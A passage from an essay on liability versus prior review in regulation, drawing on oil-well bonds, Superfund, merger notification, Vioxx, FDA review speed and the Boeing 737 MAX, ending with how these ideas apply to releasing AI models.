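The effect on launches is less clear. The firm wants to start earning sooner, but it also has a reason to wait, because a product launched on stronger evidence is likely to stay on the market longer. If testing is cheap, the first motive is stronger and the firm launches earlier than it would under liability. (The paper's introduction gives the opposite condition, but its formal result and the accompanying explanation support this one.) Replacing liability with withdrawal orders therefore tends to keep more projects going but also to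 get products launched on weaker evidence.

A regulator that controls both approval and withdrawal still cannot make a firm keep testing. If other people gain little from a good product, the firm tests too much, because it hopes to profit from products that are probably harmful without bearing the losses. Liability discourages this, and the regulator can set approval and withdrawal at their ideal thresholds. If other people gain a great deal, the firm gives up too easily. The regulator should then remove liability, approve more readily and withdraw less readily than would otherwise be ideal. A small change in either threshold does little harm in itself, and the extra testing it encourages is valuable.

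This gives a second reason to shield approved products from lawsuits, as *Riegel* did for medical devices but *Wyeth* did not for drugs. It does not depend on courts making mistakes, as Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument does. It applies only where the benefits to others are large. Henry and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 vaccines, which several governments approved for early launch while protecting manufacturers from liability.

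They also see the pattern in aviation, where approval is fairly lenient, liability matters and, in their judgement, the benefits to others are moderate. An official audit in 2015 reported that one aircraft manufacturer approved 90 per cent of the design decisions for its own planes. But a match between the theory and current practice does not show that the practice is right. The authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after two crashes, and nobody has measured the benefits to others on which the theory depends. Subsidies for testing would also weaken the case for leniency, because they encourage firms to continue without a lower standard for approval.

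### Who looks for harm after launch

A trial works only if somebody looks for harm, and looking costs money. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026), ask who should look when the regulator cannot act until a product is on the market. The firm can investigate earlier, but only by diverting resources from developing the product. Their example is OpenAI, which promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver it and later disbanded the team.

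In their model, a firm that spends more of its resources looking for harm is more likely to find out how harmful its product is, but less likely to finish it. If the firm learns nothing, the regulator can investigate after launch. Whichever of them can investigate more cheaply should do most of the investigating. In aerospace, that is probably the regulator, because innovation needs scarce talent and methods for assessing harm are well established. For digital platforms, it is probably the firm. The regulator should investigate hardest when the product's expected harm is close to its total benefit, because new information is then most likely to change the decision.

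The regulator in the model cares about consumers and ignores profits, so it would be too cautious if left alone. The law can correct this with three tools: fines, limits on the regulator's investigation budget, and rules on whether it may ban a product without proof of harm. Figueroa and colleagues show that these tools can make the regulator act efficiently, but that the firm then has no reason to investigate.

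Suppose a product is worth $100 million to consumers and earns the firm another $100 million. If its expected harm is $150 million, society should allow it unless someone finds that the harm is more than $200 million. A regulator that counts only consumers would ban it, so the law has to forbid bans without proof of harm. The firm then keeps all its profit as long as nobody knows the harm. It doesn't look for evidence, because evidence could only lead to a fine or a ban.

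If the expected harm is $250 million, the regulator should ban the product unless someone shows that the harm is much lower. The firm has a reason to look for that evidence if it can keep some of the profit from selling the product, but the regulator needs a reason to look too. Because the regulator ignores profits, it undervalues the discovery that a product is safe enough to sell. It values that discovery correctly only if it can collect the firm's whole profit as a fine and pass it on to consumers. But then the firm earns nothing even if the product is allowed, so it has no reason to look.

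The law can restore the firm's incentive only by making the regulator act less efficiently. If expected harm exceeds the benefit to consumers, the law can do this by allowing bans without proof, keeping fines below the firm's profit and limiting the regulator's budget. A firm that fears a ban then has something to gain from evidence. If expected harm is below the benefit, no combination of these tools works, because the regulator would allow the product anyway.

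Figueroa and colleagues calculate the best compromise for several levels of expected harm. With the benefit to consumers and the profit again set at $100 million each, their results are:

| Expected harm | Firm's chance of learning the harm: ideal | Firm's chance: best achievable | Regulator's chance: ideal | Regulator's chance: best achievable | Bans without proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $122 million | 34% | 0% | 29% | 29% | Forbidden |
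| $149 million | 40% | 0% | 44% | 44% | Forbidden |
| $165 million | 43% | 38% | 53% | 68% | Allowed |
| $201 million | 48% | 42% | 76% | 57% | Allowed |
| $246 million | 50% | 46% | 64% | 45% | Allowed |

*The regulator's chance applies only if the firm has learned nothing.*

In the first two rows, making the firm investigate would cost more than it was worth, so the law leaves all the investigating to the regulator. In the third row, the product's expected harm is still below its total benefit of $200 million, so banning it without proof is a mistake. The law allows this mistake because the threat of such a ban makes the firm investigate.

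Competition further weakens each firm's incentive to investigate harm, because a firm that diverts resources to doing so may lose the market to a rival. In one example, a firm without competitors would have a 48 per cent chance of learning the harm. If two firms were racing for the same market and the better-funded product nearly always won, neither would investigate. If luck played a large part in which product won, each firm would have about a 31 per cent chance of learning the harm, and the chance that at least one did would rise to 52 per cent.

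These results depend on strong assumptions. The firm cannot make the product safer after finding a problem, although the chance to do so would often be its best reason to look. It also cannot hide what it finds. Harm rarely comes to light without an investigation, so the firm does not face the accidents and lawsuits that make a strictly liable restaurant owner consider installing sprinklers. Most important for the case for a trial, the basic model assumes that the product does no harm while the regulator investigates.

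The remedy also brings back much of what a trial was meant to avoid. If the regulator can ban any product whose safety is unproven, and does not investigate for itself, the firm has to produce evidence before launch to earn anything. Figueroa and colleagues recognise that this amounts to prior approval, and find that firms would then spend more on looking for harm than is good for society.

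## Does liability reach those who cause harm? Evidence on insolvency and detection

Shavell's examples show how liability can weaken when those who cause harm escape suit or cannot pay, but the figures are only illustrative. Three later studies come closer to measuring how much these problems matter. Each examines how firms responded to a change in American law that made them easier or harder to hold to account.

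### Texas oil wells and the compulsory bond

The owner of an oil well has to plug it when production ends, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars. If the owner goes bankrupt first, the state inherits the well, which is then called an orphan well. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas law meant to prevent this. An online appendix to the paper estimates the damage from an average orphan well at roughly $120,000, nearly all of it from the risk of polluting groundwater. The smallest fifth of Texas producers each had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year, so the damage from one orphan well could exceed four years of such a firm's revenue.

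The Texas legislature passed the law in June 2001. From March 2002, every producer had to post a bond, under which an outside company guarantees payment if the producer fails to meet its obligations. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers base premiums on risk, looking at whether a producer could cover environmental costs and how safely it has operated.

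A firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when the rule would apply to them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of small firms that already had a bond with that of similar firms that did not yet need one. For departures from the industry, Boomhower instead compared the years before and after the change.

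| Size of producer | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

*Share of producers leaving the industry. Each year runs from March to the following February.*

The bond raised the share of firms leaving that year by 5 to 7 percentage points. Some of the firms that left would probably have done so soon anyway, since departures were unusually low afterwards.

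The smallest four-fifths of firms cut their output by about 5 per cent when they became bonded. Most of this production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Among the smallest three-fifths of firms, 15.6 per cent of leases changed hands that year, compared with 9 per cent in the years just before and after. The production that no other firm took over was expensive, and Boomhower thinks it may have cost society more than it was worth.

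Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule took effect and about three a month afterwards. The number of orphan wells per lease fell by 65 per cent, and violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Large firms' violations hardly changed, which fits the theory that small firms had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid liability.

Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of a well, fell by 69 per cent per active rig, but this estimate is less reliable. Half of the blowout records lack a permit number, so Boomhower used statewide totals. The estimate also measures the change from June 2001, nine months before any firm needed a bond. Firms may have prepared early, or something else may have made drilling safer. Comparing Texas with Louisiana reduces the estimated fall to 51 per cent, but leaves the results for departures and orphan wells close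 to those from Texas alone.

The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from firms taking more care and how much from careless firms leaving. It also does not test a system in which officials decide who is safe enough to drill. Texas officials only had to check that a firm had a bond, while the bond companies judged the risk and set the price. Some safe but poor firms may have been unable to get a bond and had to leave along with the dangerous ones.

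Such bonds also covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015 (Pulitzer Center, 2021). A bond that small can still drive out firms that look likely to default, because the company issuing it could lose money on them. But a producer that has a bond still has little reason to worry about damage that exceeds its own assets plus any sum it would have to repay the bond company.

### Parent companies that no longer had to pay

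Unlike the Texas law, an earlier US Supreme Court decision, in 1998, made it easier to avoid paying for pollution. Under the federal Superfund law, the owners and operators of a toxic site must pay to clean it up, which costs an average of $43 million for sites on the government's priority list. Often the operator is a subsidiary that cannot afford the cleanup, so the government tries to collect from its parent company.

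Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company was liable for a subsidiary's pollution. In seven of the eleven regional circuits, a parent could be liable because it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to do so. The other four required something closer to fraud or another abuse of the corporate form. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting plant itself, which ordinary supervision of the subsidiary did not amount to.

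The ruling therefore changed the legal position of parents with plants in the seven circuits, but made little difference in the other four. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using the reports on toxic chemicals that plants file with the EPA. Their sample covers 6,953 parent companies with an average of nearly three plants each. The main comparison is between plants with the same parent and allows for national trends in each chemical, so a parent's financial troubles or the declining use of some solvent should not distort it.

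In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their releases into the ground by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the others. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, which makes a regional explanation less likely. The affected plants' output and employment did not change, but they made 15 to 17 per cent fewer pollution-reducing improvements to equipment and processes. The extra pollution came mainly from the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts, as the judgment-proof theory predicts.

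The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. About 85 per cent of the records show no release into the ground, which makes a percentage change hard to define. Plants also report their own emissions, although they face penalties for false reports. The sample contains thousands of plants, but the law varied only between eleven circuits. Akey and Appel get a similar result when they leave out any one circuit, but a few regional differences could still affect it more than the sample size suggests.

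The study measures pounds of chemicals, so it does not show how many people fell ill. It gives some support to liability, because parent companies had evidently been more careful when they expected to pay. It also bears on whether to use regulation and liability together. Pollution rose when the threat of liability weakened, even though federal rules on handling and disposing of waste remained in force. It might have risen further without those rules, but the study had no unregulated plants with which to test this.

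### How firms arrange to have little to lose

After the ruling, the share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3 per cent. This may be because extra pollution made future bills more likely, but parents may also have chosen to leave less money in subsidiaries, where claimants could reach it. If so, the subsidiaries had few assets partly because their parents were responding to the law.

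Shavell's model takes a firm's assets as given. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, let the firm choose them. Suppose a shipping company owns ten tankers worth $20 million each, and one of them causes a spill that does $150 million of damage. The company can pay by selling most of its fleet. If it had put each tanker in a separate company beforehand, the victims could collect only the $20 million value of the tanker that spilled, and the owners would keep the other nine. The reorganisation cuts the owners' loss from such a spill by 87 per cent, even though the ships and the damage are the same.

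Paying out profits early has a similar effect. Van ’t Veld and colleagues argue that sensible owners would withdraw money before an accident could take it, so every dollar spent on safety still costs them a dollar. They are responding to a theory that poor firms might take too much care because safety spending is cheap for them, since they would lose the money in an accident anyway.

The model also predicts that liability can change the structure of an industry. Unless large firms are better at production or at preventing accidents, liability gives small firms an advantage, because they have less to lose if a disaster bankrupts them. The Texas bond reduced that advantage, and production moved towards larger firms.

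The paper's main example is the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for spills in American waters. Shell announced that it would send less oil to the United States in its own ships, and one Texas trader offered to take ownership of refiners' oil during the voyage, along with the liability, for at least ten cents a barrel. Companies with only one ship owned 29.6 per cent of the ocean-going tankers trading with the United States in 1980 and 45.5 per cent in 1991. The increase fits the theory, but it is weak evidence of the Act's effect because most of the period came before the Act.

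Oil wells are a more recent example. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) finds that low-revenue American wells are especially likely to change hands, and to go to low-revenue firms. Wells that change hands later produce about as much as other wells but are less likely to be plugged. A sale can therefore move the duty to plug a well from a company that could pay to one that may not exist when the work is due, in which case a claim would be worth little. "If the money is gone, the money is gone", the bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet says in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026).

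Compulsory bonds and insurance secure money before the activity starts, but the legislature has to set the amount, and a low amount protects only against small losses. The law can instead keep sellers liable after a sale, which gives them a reason to check who is buying. Federal rules do this for offshore wells. The consultancy Opportune's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) argues that, as a result, taxpayers have had to pay for very few of these wells, and uses this record to question proposals for larger bonds. The arrangement works only if at least one past owner still has money.

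### Mergers that nobody had to report

A rich firm can also escape liability if the authorities never look at what it has done. In 1976, Congress passed a law requiring firms to give notice of large mergers. Until then, some rivals merged quietly and combined their operations before anyone noticed, which made it impractical to separate them. In February 2001, Congress raised the main threshold for notification from $15 million to $50 million. The same kinds of mergers remained illegal, and the authorities could still challenge a small deal before or after it closed.

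This makes the change a good test of later enforcement, and *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) uses it that way. The yearly averages below come from the paper's appendix.

| | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Notifications of these mergers | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations of these mergers | 160 | 12 |
| Larger mergers, never exempt | 1,536 | 1,271 |
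| Investigations of larger mergers | 286 | 250 |

Before the exemption, the authorities investigated about 7.5 per cent of the mergers it would later cover. Afterwards they investigated 0.75 per cent, while the rate for larger mergers stayed at about 19 per cent. The figures for small mergers are partly estimates, because Wollmann could see only one of the two agencies' investigations outside the notification system and doubled that number to account for both. An error in this estimate could not explain a tenfold fall in the investigation rate.

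The exemption appears to have encouraged mergers between competitors. Mergers of all kinds became less common after 2000, so Wollmann compared mergers between competitors with mergers between firms in different industries, both below and above the new threshold. By this comparison, the exemption led to about 324 extra mergers between competitors each year. Leaving out deals worth more than $150 million lowers the estimate to 235, which is still large. Savings on paperwork and filing fees probably don't explain the increase, since firms merging across industries had the same savings.

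The study does not show that the extra mergers did any harm. Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) made this objection and noted that Wollmann had acknowledged this limitation. Some of the mergers may have cut costs, and companies may have avoided them before 2001 only because an investigation would have been slow and expensive.

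*How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann's later study of kidney dialysis, supplies some of the missing evidence. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week and use clinics near home, so a purchase worth a few million dollars can end competition in a town. Because the government sets most of the prices, clinics compete on quality. The study covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, of which companies had to report only half. When a reported deal would have greatly concentrated a local market, the authorities forced a sale of clinics in up to nine cases out of ten. They almost never did so for unreported deals, even those that created a monopoly.

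After the unreported deals that most reduced competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86 per cent, and the share needing hospital treatment rose by 4 points from 64 per cent. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have brought $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. The benefit estimate depends on a model of how clinics and patients would have behaved, and the cost estimate leaves out companies' filing costs. Those would have to reach nearly $2.1 billion to cancel out the estimated benefits.

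The pattern is different for hospitals. Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum (2023), in *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement*, studied 558 hospital mergers from 2009 to 2016 and found that prices rose by about 5 per cent on average. They found no evidence that prices rose more after unreported mergers than after reported ones. One explanation they offer is that health insurers told the authorities about worrying mergers whether or not the hospitals had to report them. Insurers negotiate hospital prices, so they have good reason to complain. Dialysis patients are unlikely to know that their clinic has changed owners, so they are unlikely to blame a merger if the clinic gets slightly worse.

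Later enforcement can therefore work without a duty to notify if an informed party has something to lose. If no informed party does, a notice requirement can fill the gap at modest cost, though it is still much weaker than a licence. Wollmann's results support notifying the authorities of a deal while they can still stop it, and most reported deals went through without an investigation.

### Heart attacks with an ordinary explanation

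Even a search for harm may be inconclusive if the harm looks like a common illness. The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. Heart attacks are common among the older people who take such drugs, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to suspect Vioxx.

The first strong warning came from a trial of about 8,000 patients, which Bombardier and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. Heart attacks were rare but about four times as common with Vioxx as with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart, which the trial could not confirm or rule out because it had no placebo group.

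A trial that did have a placebo group tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. Bresalier and colleagues reported in the same journal in 2005 that patients taking the drug suffered heart attacks, strokes and similar events at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 for those on the placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, more than five years after its approval. Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

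Evidence that a drug causes heart attacks does not show which users' heart attacks it caused. At the rates in the placebo trial, Vioxx would account for 48 per cent of events among its users (0.72 of every 1.50). American courts usually ask whether a product more likely than not caused the plaintiff's injury. A court relying on these figures alone would reject every claim, although the drug had caused nearly half of the injuries. If the share had been 52 per cent, the court would have made Merck pay for every injury, including those that would have happened anyway.

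Real juries heard other evidence and reached different verdicts. In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims, or between $35,000 and $55,000 per case by Graham's estimate. The lawsuits did lead Merck to pay, but the settlement came more than eight years after the drug went on sale. The plaintiffs also had unusual advantages, since Merck was rich, no other company made the drug, and prescription records showed who had taken it. Few people exposed to a polluted river could prove both who polluted it and that they were exposed.

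Vioxx alone cannot show how often harm of this kind goes untraced, and the only known cases are those that someone eventually traced. It also does not show that drugs should need approval before sale, because Merck had approval to sell it. Patients would have learned of the danger sooner if someone had run a large placebo-controlled trial to look for it as soon as the first warning appeared.

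## Does prior review work, and what does the wait cost?

The FDA reviewed and approved Vioxx before it went on sale, so prior approval had failed to protect Merck's patients before any court was involved. Prior approval is useful only if reviewers can tell harmful products from harmless ones beforehand, and if the wait does less harm than it prevents. Both depend partly on what reviewers stand to lose from approving a harmful product and from holding back a harmless one.

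### Why reviewers lean towards refusal or delay

Reviewers want to be surer before they approve a product because a false approval has visible victims, which a false refusal seldom does. If the possible loss L is nine times the possible gain G, a product is worth permitting when its chance of being good is above L/(G + L), or 90 per cent. If an official feels the whole loss from a false approval but only a tenth of the gain lost through a false refusal, the official's threshold rises to L/(0.1G + L), or about 99 per cent. The official then blocks every product whose chance of being good lies between 90 and 99 per cent, although each is worth permitting.

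Delay is often easier for an official than refusal because it avoids a final quarrel with the applicant. In a model by the economist Suraj Malladi, a regulator who is judged in hindsight delays even when no new information is coming, although the usual justification for delay is that better evidence will arrive.

For example, suppose a product has a 10 per cent chance of turning out harmful, and nothing that happens in the next year will change this estimate. If the official approves the product at once and it does harm, critics will call the decision reckless and the official will lose 100 points of reputation. If the official waits a year before approving it, the same harm will look like bad luck after a careful review, and the official will lose only 60. Waiting cuts the expected loss from 10 points to 6, so the official will wait unless criticism of the delay itself would take away more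 than 4.

In general, let B₀ be the blame for a quick approval that goes wrong, B₁ the blame for a slow one, and D the criticism for delay. The official prefers to wait if

(1 − r)(B₀ − B₁) > D

where r is again the probability of a good outcome. The loss to patients affects this decision only if somebody complains about it. More testing would not cure this sort of delay, but a public deadline might, because it makes lateness easy to see and so raises D.

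### What faster drug review gained and lost

The American user-fee laws set such deadlines. In return for fees from drug companies, the FDA agreed to decide most applications within six to ten months. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated how much sooner drugs reached the market as a result and what the earlier sales were worth. They put the drug companies' gain at $7 billion to $11 billion, partly because the companies could sell for longer under patent. They put patients' gain at $7 billion to $20 billion, depending on how much of a patented drug's value went to its maker.

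The combined benefit was $14 billion to $31 billion. At $100,000 per year of life, that equals 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. The life-year figures are converted from dollars that include company profits, and are not a count of patients who lived longer.

Philipson and colleagues estimated the most harm that faster review could have done by attributing to the new law all the harm from nine drugs withdrawn between 1998 and 2005, a total of about 56,000 life-years lost. On these figures, faster review was clearly worthwhile, though the margin depends on the dollar value assigned to a year of life. In *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, Philipson and Sun (2007) put the maximum safety cost at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The top of that range, which values a life-year at about $300,000, is more than the lowest estimate of the benefit.

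A more serious problem is that they counted harm using reports that patients, doctors and companies choose to send to the FDA. Those reports attributed 1,349 deaths to Vioxx. The FDA warns against using them to work out how often a drug causes harm. For some kinds of drug, about 94 per cent of bad reactions go unreported. As the Vioxx case showed, a doctor has little reason to report a heart attack in an older patient as a side effect.

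Graham and colleagues' estimate of the harm from Vioxx avoids this problem because it compares heart attacks among patients in a large Californian health plan who took different painkillers. About 44 per cent of the 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases that Graham's team estimated nationwide would have been fatal, which is roughly 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. If each person who died lost 16.2 years of life, the figure Philipson and colleagues used, the life-years lost to Vioxx alone were at least eleven times the number that Philipson's team had allowed for all nine drugs.

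| | Life-years |
|---|---|
| Gained from faster review | 140,000–310,000 |
| Lost to nine withdrawn drugs, from voluntary reports | up to 56,000 |
| Lost to Vioxx alone, from Graham and colleagues' estimate | 627,000–998,000 |
| Lost to Vioxx in one average year on the market | 118,000–187,000 |

If the lost years are discounted at 9 per cent and valued at $100,000 each, the lower estimate for Vioxx is still about $32 billion, slightly more than the highest estimate of the programme's benefits. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, objected that the death toll was the product of a model and its assumptions. That is true, but the voluntary reports are almost certainly a worse guide to the total.

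The recalculation is wrong in the opposite direction if it attributes every death to faster review. Without the user fees, the FDA would probably still have approved Vioxx, only later. A delay that shortened the drug's time on the market by a year would have avoided roughly the loss in the last row of the table, which is about as large as the lower estimates of the programme's benefit. It would have avoided less if the trials that exposed the danger had also started later. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether faster review did more good than harm.

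The Vioxx case suggests that a longer review is useful when new evidence arrives during it. The trial that first linked the drug to heart attacks appeared in print eighteen months after approval, so a review that lasted eighteen months longer could have taken the result into account. A year's delay with no new evidence would only have kept the drug from patients.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed its review

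Drug reviewers may be too slow because few people notice the harm that delay causes. In aviation, the manufacturer knows precisely how much a delay would cost it and can press the regulator to prevent one. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted airlines to be able to fly its 737 MAX without simulator training for pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a contract under which Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines at least $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more.

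Boeing applied for certification in June 2012, and the FAA granted it in March 2017. The agency spent little of that time on the part that later mattered most, software called MCAS. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted in a different position, made it less stable in some conditions. The software could push the nose down without a command from the pilot, based on readings from a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft.

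The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing. Henry and colleagues note that since 2005 the agency has delegated the testing and certification of many aircraft parts to the industry. Authorised Boeing employees checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review the plane's certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals and knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The panel thought that the FAA office overseeing Boeing might have had too few specialists, but it did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use.

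The congressional investigators found several points at which a better-informed FAA might have intervened:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency.
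- In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and more training.
- In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.
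- In June 2016, one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS activating repeatedly. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the employee did not pass them on to the agency. Both problems contributed to the crashes.

Boeing did not have to disclose the 2012 test, and the investigators accept that it broke no rule by not disclosing some other information. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the Boeing representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

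Democratic staff wrote the congressional report, and its language is harsher than that of the other investigations, but all of them agree on the main point. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*, reports that the OIG also thought the FAA still had much work to do on its certification process.

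A longer review of the same papers would probably not have helped. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS across several documents and not updated some of them after the redesign. The hazard analysis reached the FAA too late to influence the design. The panel also warned that an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe if its systems interact in ways nobody foresaw. Shavell saw the same weakness in fire codes, but here an official with the right documents could have found the danger before anyone died.

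### Grounding the aircraft

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if the stabilizer on the tail moved when it shouldn't, but it let other planes of the same model keep flying. The directive was much like a warning added to a drug's label. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also the same model, crashed 132 days after the first crash, killing another 157 people.

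The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash. KTVZ reports that every other country had done so by then and that an FAA engineer had drafted an analysis putting the risk of death at 13 times the agency's standard. 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded* reports that officials at headquarters and in Seattle chose not to ground it at once. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* gives a more favourable account of the same official review. It reports that the agency was waiting for more detailed data and did not override its staff's recommendations.

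No MAX crashed during those three days, so leaving it flying after the first accident was the more harmful decision. Henry and colleagues argue that regulators have a reason to be patient with products already in use, because further use provides free information. But getting that information does serious harm when it comes from another crash.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX, a withdrawal of approval that it could later reverse. The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, or about $1 billion a month. During that time, Boeing changed the software and the training, and investigators found other safety problems. The FAA in effect repeated its prior review, this time knowing what to look for. The grounding prevented further deaths until the repairs were complete, but it came only after two accidents had shown that the original approval was wrong.

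Delegation also weakened the checks between approval and the first crash. In August 2017, Boeing complained to a supplier that the alert for disagreement between the two external sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing accepted a plan to delay the repair until 2020. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did not acknowledge the fault until after the Lion Air crash. A regulator that relies on a manufacturer's employees before approval may therefore also rely on them afterward to learn that the approval was a mistake.

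### The share caught, the share blocked and the cost of waiting

One bad approval does not show that a review system is worse than having none. To compare them, a regulator needs to know the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch, the share of good ones that they block, and the value lost for each month of delay. Call these a, b and v, and suppose a review takes t months. Leaving aside reviewers' salaries, review is worthwhile if

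(1 − r)aL > rbG + r(1 − b)vt

The left-hand side is the harm that review prevents. The right-hand side is the benefit lost when reviewers block good products, plus the loss from delaying the good products they approve.

Suppose nine in ten products are good, each bringing society $100 million, and the rest are harmful, each costing it $500 million. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of the harmful products and block 5 per cent of the good ones. A review takes 12 months, and each month of delay to a good product costs $2 million. Review then brings an average net gain of $15 million per product, but changing any one of several assumptions can turn that gain into a loss.

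| | Harm prevented | Lost with blocked products | Lost to delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $40.0m | $4.5m | $20.5m | $15.0m |
| Reviewers catch only 40% of harmful products | $20.0m | $4.5m | $20.5m | −$5.0m |
| Review takes 24 months | $40.0m | $4.5m | $41.0m | −$5.5m |
| Later withdrawal would prevent 60% of the harm anyway | $16.0m | $4.5m | $20.5m | −$9.0m |
| Only one product in 100 is harmful | $4.0m | $5.0m | $22.6m | −$23.5m |

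Reviewers are as accurate in the fourth row as in the first, but review is less useful because withdrawal would have stopped most of the harm without it. L should therefore include only the harm that would remain despite liability and withdrawal. The last row shows why examining every case can be wasteful where harm is rare, unless the harm is very large or the review very quick.

The records on drugs and aircraft provide these figures only partly. Nine withdrawals are a count of the false approvals that somebody noticed, but they do not show how many harmful drugs the FDA kept off the market. The share of good products blocked is even harder to find, because a refused drug never goes on sale and nobody sees how well it would have worked. The user-fee study comes closest to measuring the harm from delay, but its estimate of the benefits still varies by a factor of two.

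Aircraft have an excellent safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and counted one passenger death on American airlines in more than ten years. This is evidence against the idea that certification usually fails. But pilots and mechanics also contribute to this record, as does manufacturers' fear of lawsuits, so it doesn't show how much of the safety comes from prior review.

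A more direct test is to give reviewers a mixture of harmful and harmless cases without telling them which is which, then count their mistakes. This would be slow and expensive for a drug application that takes ten months to assess, but much more practical for decisions that take seconds, such as whether to approve an AI agent's next command.

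## Releasing AI systems: a licence first or liability after

Releasing an AI model is a much larger decision than approving one command, because people may use the model for millions of tasks that nobody listed beforehand. The company that trains the model (the developer) often sells access to another company (the deployer), which builds a product for its own users. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), other people can keep copies permanently.

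Harm can be hard to trace through this chain. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model with openly available weights. A patient who follows the chatbot's bad advice may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is also responsible. A worse failure could cost more than any developer owns. In the most extreme case, human extinction, no lawsuit would be possible.

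A licence avoids these problems if officials can recognise a dangerous model before anyone uses it. The main doubt about licensing is whether they can, and this doubt is why some scholars still prefer liability.

### Damages for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that no regulator could write rules that would make a very capable AI system safe, because nobody yet knows how to build a safe one. But developers who have to pay for any harm have a reason to look for safety methods that aren't in any rules.

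This argument requires strict liability. Under negligence, a court would mostly ask whether the developer had followed established practice. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* describes a developer that does all the standard tests before someone gets round the model's safeguards and runs a huge scam. The developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Weil wants courts to treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which people are already strictly liable.

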